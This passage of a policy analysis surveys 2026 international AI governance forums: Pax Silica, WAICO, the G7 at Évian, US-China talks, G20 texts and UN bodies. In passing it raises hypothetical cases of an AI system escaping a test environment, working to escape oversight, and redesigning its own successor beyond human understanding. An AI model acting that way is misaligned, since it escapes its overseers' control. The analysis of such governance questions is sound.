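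Countries join Pax Silica by signing a non-binding declaration. Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India signed during the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026. Ten more partners joined around the time of a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June: Panama, Chile, Argentina, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, the EU and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24 and note that Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

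The AI Opportunity Partnership came out of the same June summit and has a wider membership, with 35 signatories including the United States. It is a statement about policy more than supplies. The full text is in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* and has three priorities:

- regulation that promotes innovation and investment;
- cooperation on energy, minerals, skilled labour and chips, including possible joint exports of AI technology;
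- private investment across borders, with wider access to computing power and to both open and closed models.

The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the Pax Silica AI declaration. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, argued that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The signatories "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment and "support" policies that advance innovation. They do not promise to repeal or avoid any rule, although in June MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) described them as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government with strict AI laws could sign the declaration and argue that its laws build the trust that innovation needs.

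A smaller group went further on 15 November, when the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. They did not name China, but they referred to economic coercion and "non-market practices", terms that American officials often use about it.

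Helberg describes Pax Silica as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", and a pilot at Panama's ports shows what that action might be. Companies shipping chips, AI equipment or minerals would verify their cargo electronically and get through customs faster. The State Department would pay up to $50 million and could later extend the system to other members. Because shippers without trusted status could wait longer, companies would have a practical reason to meet the grouping's security requirements. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already announced a framework in February 2026 to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

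The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract. Even the full amount would be small for semiconductors, since a single advanced chip factory costs many billions of dollars.

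Bean defends the initiative but lists critics' complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what it offers without a public plan. They thought the attraction for many members, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, was reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

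China objects that the grouping shuts others out. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called it "an exclusive small circle" that politicises and blockades the supply chain. It is fair to call the grouping exclusive, since Washington chooses its partners while WAICO is open to any state. But China itself restricts exports of critical minerals, which is one reason other countries want new suppliers.

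### Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks after the country joined Pax Silica.

Kazakhstan's two memberships don't formally conflict, since Pax Silica concerns supply chains and WAICO concerns access and skills. Kazakhstan has good reasons to want both, because it has minerals that Western manufacturers need and it borders China and Russia. A country in this position gains little by choosing a side before either grouping requires it to.

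Kazakhstan might later have to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. Pax Silica's members often refer to "trusted" technology, and if that comes to mean data centres without Chinese equipment, Kazakhstan could find it hard to accept Chinese help through WAICO. For now its membership of the American grouping is fairly light, and it is not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco declaration. India has been more selective, signing both that declaration and the original Pax Silica one but staying out of WAICO.

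### The G7 at Évian

The United States also works with its closest allies in the G7, but it can't control the agenda there in the same way. France held the presidency in 2026 and hosted the leaders at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June.

France invited AI executives to meet the G7 leaders, a move Tanner and colleagues called unprecedented. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and several start-ups attended a working lunch, where the conversation covered regulation, networks and infrastructure. France had also brought company heads and national leaders together at its Paris summit the year before. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the G7's discussions as partner countries, but China did not.

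The leaders adopted nine declarations, in which the most detailed commitments on AI were about children. They agreed that companies should build safety into their products from the start and adapt a chatbot's language to a child's age, and that governments should coordinate against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also wanted advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards a common framework. By contrast, the United States supported language on national sovereignty at the G20 less than three months later. It may be more willing to share rules when the harm is familiar and hardly any voter would defend it.

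The leaders' texts left out the G7's own reporting framework, through which developers describe how they manage risks, although officials had updated it only a month earlier. Leaders discussed supply-chain security and sharing information about AI incidents, but they did not publicly support the framework, which is the only G7 process that already collects information from companies. A one-sentence endorsement would have been easy to include, especially with several of those companies present.

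### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round took place after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

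AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

That aim is easy for both governments to accept because neither has to give anything up. Both fear that criminals or terrorists could use a frontier model to attack banks. But such a protocol would not limit what the two states themselves do with AI, or cover a model that escapes its developer's control.

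Bessent also said that the United States could talk because "we are in the lead". He wanted to build American values into best practices that the United States would then "roll out" to the world. The Fudan analysis questions the size of that lead, citing a Stanford report that put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Other measures show a gap of months, but either gap is small enough for each side to worry that slowing down alone would let the other pull ahead.

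Chip sales test goodwill between the two countries more than statements do. Around the time of the Beijing meeting, the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, an advanced but not top-ranking chip. The terms gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing suspect tampering. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. A government that thinks the other's chips might contain a backdoor is unlikely to let the other's inspectors examine its models.

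After Trump and Xi met again in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It was the second time in four months that the two governments had announced a dialogue. The incident channel was the more useful addition, because if an AI agent running in one country broke into a network in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

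The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

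The lack of a written text matters because Bessent's version would extend the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to every kind of military decision. In an oral understanding, "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switches the system on. Neither government can accuse the other of breaking an unwritten promise, and their armed forces have no text to turn into orders. The San Francisco Declaration, signed the same month, shows that the United States could agree on a written text when it wanted one, though it did so with friendly governments.

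### Does a deal between the two have to come first?

One argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have much of the world's AI computing power. If either country refused a limit on frontier models, the limit would not cover many of the leading developers, and the other country would then hesitate to apply it at home. Two governments can also share secret information about incidents more easily than the UN's 193 member states can.

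The wider forums seem to depend on the United States and China as well. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download and how to report risks that AI poses to the financial system. Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact faces the same difficulty.

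The case against talks between the United States and China is that two governments would be deciding for everyone else, and they would choose the problems that worry them most. For example, the simplest way to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" is to stop companies from releasing models for anyone to download. Universities and small firms in poorer countries rely on those models because they are cheap and can run on local machines. The US and Chinese governments would bear little of the harm. Some Brookings participants also worried that Pax Silica and WAICO were already encouraging governments to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

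Waiting for the United States and China would also delay work that doesn't need them. A health ministry can test a chatbot in its own language, and European governments can regulate what companies sell in Europe, whatever happened in Shenzhen. The argument for the two countries going first is much stronger for severe risks from frontier models, where one uncooperative country could undo the others' efforts.

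Whether the United States and China should make a deal alone depends on what it covers. They could reasonably agree by themselves on how to warn each other about an incident. But rules on who may use or release advanced models would affect every country, so other governments should have a chance to object before the two settle them. Those governments can only object if there is a written proposal to read.

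## Where the forums overlap and where they contradict each other

The forums contradict each other less often than the rivalry between their founders suggests, mainly because governments leave out what they can't agree on. The open conflicts are over who should write technical standards and whether any international body should check on developers.

### Who belongs where

The table shows which of eight governments signed the New Delhi declaration and which belong to each of four groupings. "Guest" means a government joined the G7's discussions in 2026 without being a member, and a question mark means its signature is unconfirmed. The totals leave out guests. All eight governments also have a vote in the UN General Assembly.

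| State | New Delhi declaration | G20 | G7 | WAICO | AI Opportunity Partnership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | 3 or 4 |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Guest | Yes | ? | 3 or 4 |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| India | Yes | Yes | Guest | No | ? | 2 or 3 |
| South Africa | No | Yes, but shut out in 2026 | No | Yes | ? | 2 or 3 |
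| Kenya | Yes | Only through the African Union | Guest | ? | ? | 1 to 3 |
| Switzerland | Yes | No | No | No | ? | 1 or 2 |

India's entry in the last column is easy to get wrong. India has a bilateral agreement with Washington that is also called the AI Opportunity Partnership, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. That agreement doesn't show that India signed the 35-signatory statement.

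The kind of seat a country holds matters more than how many seats it has. The United States and China can each block a G20 text, and each leads a grouping of its own, so both can act without the UN. Brazil has the widest choice of forums among the developing countries here, with a veto in the G20, founding membership of WAICO and an invitation to the G7. India has stayed out of WAICO but has signed two American-led declarations on supply chains and technology security.

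South Africa has much less choice than you would expect from its total. The United States kept it out of the G20's meetings this year, and WAICO is still being set up, so for most of 2026 the UN was the only working forum in this group where South Africa had a vote. Kenya could speak at the G7 but not block anything, and it is represented at the G20 only as one of the African Union's 55 members. Switzerland has the lowest total, but it is rich, hosts much of the UN's work on AI and will set the agenda of the next AI summit.

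Governments that rely on the UN have a reason to want it to do more, but a lack of alternatives can't fully explain the support for a larger UN role. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission jointly asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems pass certain levels of capability (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Of the eight states in the table, only Kenya and South Africa had signed the appeal by then. Canada and Germany also signed, although they have seats in both the G7 and the G20.

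### Five subjects compared

The next table compares the New Delhi declaration, the UN co-chairs' summary, the two main Chapel Hill texts, the AI Opportunity statement, WAICO's announced aims and some newer proposals. "Silent" means that important texts omit the subject, even if others cover it.

| Subject | Where it appears | Where it is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | UN Scientific Panel's report; British plan for the Manchester Compact | New Delhi, Chapel Hill, AI Opportunity | Silent |
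| Capacity-building | UN, New Delhi, WAICO; more narrowly in Chapel Hill and AI Opportunity | None of them | Same aim, different means |
| Human rights | UN co-chairs' summary | Chapel Hill, AI Opportunity | Silent |
| Technical standards | Chapel Hill; WAICO's aims; China's statements | AI Opportunity | In conflict |
| Incident reporting | British plan; September appeal; US-China channel | Chapel Hill, AI Opportunity | Silent |

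What a government signs in one forum is a poor guide to its concerns about AI. In June 2026 the G7's leaders promised to coordinate more closely on the risks of advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Less than three months later all seven governments, as G20 members, accepted the Chapel Hill texts, which contain nothing on severe risks.

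Every forum supports capacity-building, but the term covers very different kinds of help. In their G20 statement at Chapel Hill, ministers mentioned developing countries only once, in a sentence about helping them run systems of intellectual property law. The Carolina Principles add voluntary training and technology partnerships. In the AI Opportunity statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the partners plan to explore opportunities to "jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, networks and models that AI services run on. WAICO likewise intends to match suppliers with users. Both the American and the Chinese versions could leave a poor country with useful equipment and a long-term dependence on the seller, whereas the UN has no products to sell but can offer less help.

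Two G20 texts on AI in public services differ in how they refer to human rights. In September 2025 South Africa's task force supported this use of AI "whilst respecting human rights", according to the G20's *Chair's Statement*. A year later ministers at Chapel Hill also supported it, but asked for privacy, accountability and respect for "fundamental freedoms". Most safeguards that satisfy one text would satisfy the other. The newer phrase is narrower, though, because it doesn't obviously include equal treatment or a right to health care, which matter when a ministry uses AI to decide who gets a service. South Africa's wording also had weaker backing, since a chair's statement doesn't need every member's approval.

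There is conflict over technical standards. The Carolina Principles refer governments to standards development organisations, where companies do much of the drafting, while China wants the UN to be the main channel. Tanner and colleagues reported that participants in the July discussion at Brookings thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. If that happened, a company selling in both markets might have to build and test its agents twice, and American and Chinese agents might be unable to interact safely.

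Several smaller groups have taken up incident reporting at once, which is the opposite of the problem with severe risks. The September appeal includes shared reporting of serious safety incidents. Britain wants developers to report incidents quickly, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel of their own. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and AI companies also promised in a Paris declaration on 9 November to warn one another of serious incidents and to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities.

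These efforts can complement each other. A confidential call between Washington and Beijing might prevent a crisis, while a public report lets other developers fix the same fault. But they need a common definition of an incident. If an AI agent escapes a test environment and does no damage, one scheme might count it and another might not, so their totals would not be comparable. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions, and the G7's updated reporting framework comes with efforts to promote the OECD's existing system for classifying incidents.

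### Does "human control of AI" mean the same thing everywhere?

Governments that disagree about regulation can often agree that humans should control AI, partly because they mean different things by "control".

The usual UN term is "human oversight". The Global Dialogue discusses it together with human rights, transparency and accountability, and is not allowed to discuss military AI. A typical case of oversight would be an official who can review and reverse an AI system's decision to refuse someone a benefit.

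The United States and China have mostly used the phrase about weapons, and in 2024 they applied it to nuclear weapons. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, humans must be involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described the understanding as covering "major" military decisions and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The difference is large, because a rule for major decisions might cover a missile launch but not the thousands of smaller choices an army makes with AI in an ordinary week.

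Xi Jinping has used the phrase more broadly, calling in Shenzhen for the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Donald Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering. The two governments had agreed more easily on terminology. In September the White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

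Neither the Chapel Hill statement nor the Carolina Principles uses the word "control". The statement uses "human-centric" three times, always to describe innovation or adoption. The term concerns whom the technology should serve, so a system that nobody could switch off might still qualify as human-centric if it served people well.

Britain means something more demanding by control. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there must be control "at every level", so that AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also quoted the letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported that companies are already using AI to build their next models. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's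 ability to oversee and control them.

A hypothetical case shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose an AI system redesigns its own successor inside a company's laboratory, and no employee can follow the changes. This clearly breaks the British principle, but a rule on military decisions would not apply to it, and it is compatible with everything in the Chapel Hill texts. At the UN, a delegate could raise it under human oversight, but the Dialogue has no agreed standard for judging it.

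Suppose an officer must approve each strike that an AI system recommends, but has ten seconds to decide and almost never refuses. This satisfies Bessent's rule because a human is involved. Under the British definition, the officer is probably not in control, since ten seconds is too short to tell whether the system has made a mistake. The 2025 International AI Safety Report makes a similar distinction, according to the House of Lords Library, the research service of Britain's upper house. Loss of control can be active, when a system works to escape oversight, or passive, when people stop exercising proper oversight. The officer's case is passive, and requiring only that a human be involved would not prevent it.

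These meanings are compatible, but leaders could all approve a Manchester Compact that says humans must stay in control of AI while each understanding that promise differently. The compact would have to specify what people must be able to stop, and at what point, before anyone could tell whether a government was keeping its word.

The governments contradict each other on who should make the rules, and better definitions won't settle that disagreement. At the General Assembly in September, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that the United States would resist attempts to rein in AI.

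### Two scientific reports and one scientist

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel's report appear to duplicate each other. Both review published research, and neither makes formal recommendations. Yoshua Bengio leads both, sharing the role with Maria Ressa at the UN. Their 2026 editions came out five months apart.

The safety report covers only general-purpose AI, its risks and the safeguards against them, while the UN panel must also cover AI's benefits. The panel's first report had seven subject areas, including the economy, culture, human rights and children's safety. Britain arranged the work on the safety report, but the House of Lords Library says the countries at the 2023 summit commissioned it together.

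The safety report and the UN panel also get their authority from different sources, since the report has a British secretariat and the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. A government that had no part in the Bletchley Park summit has more reason to trust the UN panel. A government that dislikes the UN, as the current American one does, may find the safety report easier to use.

The reports agree on many findings. Tanner and colleagues list job disruption, biological risks, threats to personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks among the subjects both reports cover. Both also found weaknesses in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The UN panel said more about problems that affect countries without a frontier developer, such as failures in less common languages and dependence on foreign computing power.

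This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two teams that read the same studies under the same scientist will tend to reach the same conclusions and make the same mistakes. Diplomats shouldn't treat the UN report as an independent check on the other report.

The repetition is still mostly useful, because the reports reach different readers. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the reports had helped bring the forums' views of risk closer together. They also noted that the safety reports' three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and risks to society as a whole) now appear in Chinese AI law. If Chinese and European officials sort risks the same way, they can at least compare their assessments.

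However, some of the work is probably wasteful. The safety report already covers the latest test scores of frontier models, so when the UN panel's members review them too, they have less time for subjects that nobody else reviews on the same scale. The panel's planned shorter papers on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work would overlap much less with the report.

### How much of the overlap is waste?

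Researchers have counted what governments and institutions produce to govern AI, but have not measured how much of it is redundant. The most ambitious recent attempt is *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that experts discussed at Brookings in April 2026. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's three tools.

One tool is a "stack", which sorts instruments by how abstract they are, from broad principles to practical tools. A "map" groups them by subject, such as transparency, safety or accountability, using categories from the OECD's AI principles and an American framework for managing AI risk. A third tool traces links between instruments. An "anchor" is an instrument that others build on, and a "hook" is one that connects to an anchor. The G7's reporting framework is an anchor for other instruments that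 deal with identifying and managing risk, and a hook where it connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

The stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Each layer is a type of instrument, so the new layers may fill gaps rather than duplicate existing work. For example, a principle that AI should be safe does little until someone writes a standard that defines "safe" and someone else writes a test for it. Those are three layers with no duplication. The number of layers also doesn't measure duplication within a layer, such as two nearly identical declarations of principle.

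The counts by Global Partners Digital and by Turobov and colleagues have a similar limit. They show how much activity there is and how often forums choose the same subjects, but none of the three studies estimates how much of that activity could stop without loss.

Participants in the April discussion were concerned about differences in the instruments' terms, definitions and scope, but did not think that the number of instruments was itself a problem. Because of these differences, people spend time reconciling obligations when they could be improving their systems. Some participants thought that this burden falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies. Participants also argued that a good guide to how existing frameworks match would show companies that following one largely satisfies the others. If that is right, much of the wasted effort is in paperwork, and companies face few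 rules that conflict.

One speaker distinguished real divergence from differences that appear only because governments are moving in the same direction at different speeds. Participants mostly thought that governments differed more in language and infrastructure than in their underlying goals. That is plausible for technical frameworks but too hopeful about the forums as a whole. China and the United States disagree about who should write standards, and agreeing on terminology will not resolve that.

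Removing every difference would also have a drawback. The participants warned that common rules can be weakened to whatever the least willing government will accept, and the New Delhi declaration is a fair example. Repetition can help when a smaller group of governments restates a stronger promise elsewhere, because this keeps the promise available for a later agreement. That benefit justifies the effort of another declaration, but there is no such benefit in a second incident form on which a company reports the same facts in a different order.

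The hardest contradiction to resolve may be between two positions that the same governments have endorsed. On 2 September 2026 Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye joined the consensus at Chapel Hill, where ministers called on members to preserve national sovereignty over emerging technologies. Nineteen days later all four signed the appeal for a possible international institution that could verify what developers do. They can formally support both, because the Chapel Hill texts allow for "international discussions" and the appeal is only a request that UN members explore the idea. They would have to choose if someone proposed sending foreign inspectors into a laboratory on their territory.

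## Why the forums are hard to coordinate, and proposals for doing it

To coordinate the forums, somebody has to carry a finding, a definition or a promise from one meeting into the text of the next. Nobody has that job now, and some governments don't want anyone to have it. Before most of these forums existed, scholars were already debating whether AI needs one central body.

### How promises get lost between meetings

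A host has about a year to produce a result that people will associate with it. Finishing a predecessor's work earns little credit and may reopen an old quarrel. France did not take up the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, and the G20 texts agreed under the United States do not mention the AI for Africa Initiative that leaders had welcomed ten months earlier. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) calls the resulting meetings "pageantry", with governments competing to host events that end in symbolic declarations. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for the Geneva summit after talks with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026), but good relations between two leaders don't oblige either to continue work on a particular promise.

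The AI summits, the G20 and the G7 also have no permanent staff. Once a host's team disbands, no official is responsible for finding out what became of a commitment. Permanent staff would only partly solve this. UNESCO has many, and all 193 of its members adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. UNESCO could count how many members then worked with it on the tools for carrying out the recommendation, but *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) noted that fewer than a quarter had done so and that the rest faced no consequences.

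Small states can't send experts to every forum. By the dates Tanner and colleagues list, a government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy in person in the summer of 2026 needed staff in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai within about six weeks. A ministry with one AI specialist has to choose, and then it has nobody who can tell delegates in Geneva what happened in Shanghai. Delegates who attend several forums are one of the main ways ideas travel between them, and most of those delegates come from large countries. Online sessions save the air fare, but the specialist still has to find time for each one.

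Powerful governments prefer forums they control. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe how rich countries tried to move trade-related intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. A government that leads its own AI grouping has a similar reason to keep it separate. If Pax Silica and WAICO were formally linked, Washington and Beijing would have to hear each other's objections to American security rules and Chinese standards.

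Finally, where texts need consensus, one member can stop a forum from linking itself to another, which can lead countries to create yet another forum. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019. After the veto, talks moved to the OECD, and 15 countries launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, without China.

### What would have to pass between the 2027 meetings

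The 2027 meetings fall in a helpful order. The UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, the AI summit follows in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, and G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. Scientific evidence could therefore reach a broad political meeting before it reaches the G20, a smaller forum where the United States and China must both agree to the text.

The planning has not followed that order. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported the outline of the Geneva summit on 12 August. The President of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs on 16 October, according to the United Nations, so they were not in post when Switzerland chose its priorities.

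The table lists what the three meetings could usefully hand over. Its deadlines, which no forum has adopted, are estimates based on earlier rounds, in which India circulated a revised draft at least nine days before its summit and G20 ministers settled their AI texts in early September.

| From and to | What would pass | By when | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue to Geneva summit | The UN Scientific Panel's next report; any "common understandings" between governments | Mid-May for the programme, early June for the draft declaration | The Dialogue's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, to the Swiss delegate, Fabiola Gianotti |
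| UN Dialogue to British G20 | The panel's evidence on outside testing and on controlling AI agents | July | The panel's co-chairs, in a briefing for G20 officials |
| Geneva summit to British G20 | A definition of a serious incident; any agreed wording on tests | End of July, before ministers finish negotiating | Swiss officials to the British sherpa |
| British G20 to UN | Whether members want the panel and the Dialogue to continue, and who will pay | Late November, during the Assembly session that reviews both | G20 members' ambassadors in New York |

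The first handover is the tightest, with 48 days between the end of the Dialogue and the start of the summit. Switzerland could make it easier by leaving space in its draft for the UN's conclusions and by sending its summit team to New York. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the Dialogue will take place back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. Many of the officials the team needs to consult may therefore be there anyway.

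Switzerland isn't a G20 member, so it cannot propose text there. Britain would have to put the Swiss wording into its own draft or invite Switzerland as a guest.

The last handover is the hardest politically. Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, asked G20 leaders to plan how their countries would support the UN panel and Dialogue. The United States voted against the panel's membership and could block such a plan in Manchester. Britain could still publish one in a chair's statement, which would show the General Assembly the other members' views.

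### One central body or many?

Cihon and colleagues compared a central body with many separate ones by looking at how governments have managed trade, the environment and other fields. They define centralisation as how far one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a subject. They thought a central body would have more power and cost less to take part in, but would be slow to set up and hard to fix. They did not choose between the two, because the outcome depends so much on the design.

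Roberts and colleagues want governments to strengthen what they call a weak regime complex, in which existing institutions mostly work in isolation, before creating new institutions. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, consider consolidation premature and would expand the present network. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* takes the most resigned view, arguing that governance will increasingly take shape where banks, hospitals and city governments use AI.

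One argument against a new central body is that negotiations among many countries can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% tariff cut under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. At the pace the UN Scientific Panel reported, the length of some software tasks that AI agents can complete would double at least 13 times in 91 months.

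But the existing forums are quick only at issuing statements. The Council of Europe's convention is still not in force two and a half years after its adoption, and governments have not agreed at any summit on the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. The slowness of treaties is a good reason to use existing institutions in the meantime, but it doesn't show that those institutions are fast enough.

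Roberts and colleagues judge an arrangement's legitimacy by whether it helps states and others coordinate to their mutual benefit and whether it makes decisions democratically. A UN agency would do well on the second criterion because every member state would have a part in giving it authority. More companies, researchers and charities can contribute to a looser set of forums, though a charity with little money cannot attend them all.

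Another risk is that the industry gains too much influence over its regulators. Lobbyists could concentrate their efforts on a single body, but having many bodies favours whoever can afford to attend every meeting. The second problem is already visible with AI. Executives from Nvidia and Anthropic sit on the AI for Good commission. Nvidia also took part at Chapel Hill and Anthropic at Évian, and few small states are as well represented.

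Forum shopping can help as well as harm. Campaigners for a landmine ban took the issue out of a slow disarmament forum, which led to the Ottawa Treaty. But Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States has led most of the successful moves from one forum to another. Having several forums helps poor countries build capacity, since they can accept help from both Washington and Shanghai. It is dangerous when the goal is to limit frontier models, because the governments with the most developers can focus on whichever forum requires the least of them.

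A central body would prevent that only if those governments joined, and they might demand weak rules in return. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement faced this trade-off. They settled for national pledges with few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

Cihon and colleagues argue that the worst outcome would be a badly designed central body, "a fate worse than fragmentation". Organisations find it hard to change their own rules. Governments could cite an ineffective body as a reason not to start another, and a public failure would discredit the next proposal, even a good one.

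Kerry and colleagues think having many forums protects against this. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can go around a broken connection, and they welcome some duplication because it lets governments try different approaches and see which work. The comparison suits research and testing methods, which can spread by any route, but it suits limits on frontier models much less well, since almost any effective limit depends on Washington and Beijing. Kerry and colleagues accept this for military AI, writing that no broader consensus is possible unless the two countries agree.

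Proposals for a central body often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Roberts and colleagues object that AI, unlike nuclear technology, does not depend on scarce materials, and that governments have not agreed on its danger as they did on that of nuclear weapons. Even with these advantages, the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

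Both objections are weaker than they were in 2024. Frontier models need advanced chips, and most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States and China. The September appeal for an international institution also shows wider concern about the danger, though neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed it when it came out.

The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks. The argument for accepting different rules is convincing for uses like a hospital's scheduling software, which don't need a global regulator. The case for a central body is strong for the few developers that train the most capable models, and Cihon and colleagues allow for one with a limited set of subjects. But such a body lacks the consent of the two governments it would most need.

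### Rival forums and hollow forums

Alden and Chan, of the London School of Economics, distinguish two dangers that people often group together. "Fragmentation risk" is that rival regimes, one centred on the G7 and one led by China, will split technical standards and disrupt supply chains. "Hollowness risk" is that new bodies such as the UN panel and Dialogue will lack the resources to change anything. They think both risks become worse if the companies that build AI do not take part.

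Rival regimes need links, such as a shared standard or a regular meeting, while a hollow body needs money, staff and a lasting mandate. These remedies can interfere with each other. If governments respond to rivalry by creating a coordinating committee but don't fund it, they add another hollow body.

So far, hollowness is a more advanced problem than the split in standards, which is still mostly a forecast. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), and WAICO has yet to show a budget or working staff. The United States now puts more effort into Pax Silica than into the G7's own process, so the G7 is less of a pole than Alden and Chan expected.

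### Lessons from trade and the environment

Trade is the best example of governments bringing order to overlapping arrangements. The GATT existed alongside many regional, bilateral and sectoral deals, which gradually came together under the WTO. Its members accepted common principles, such as equal treatment for every member, and the organisation became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

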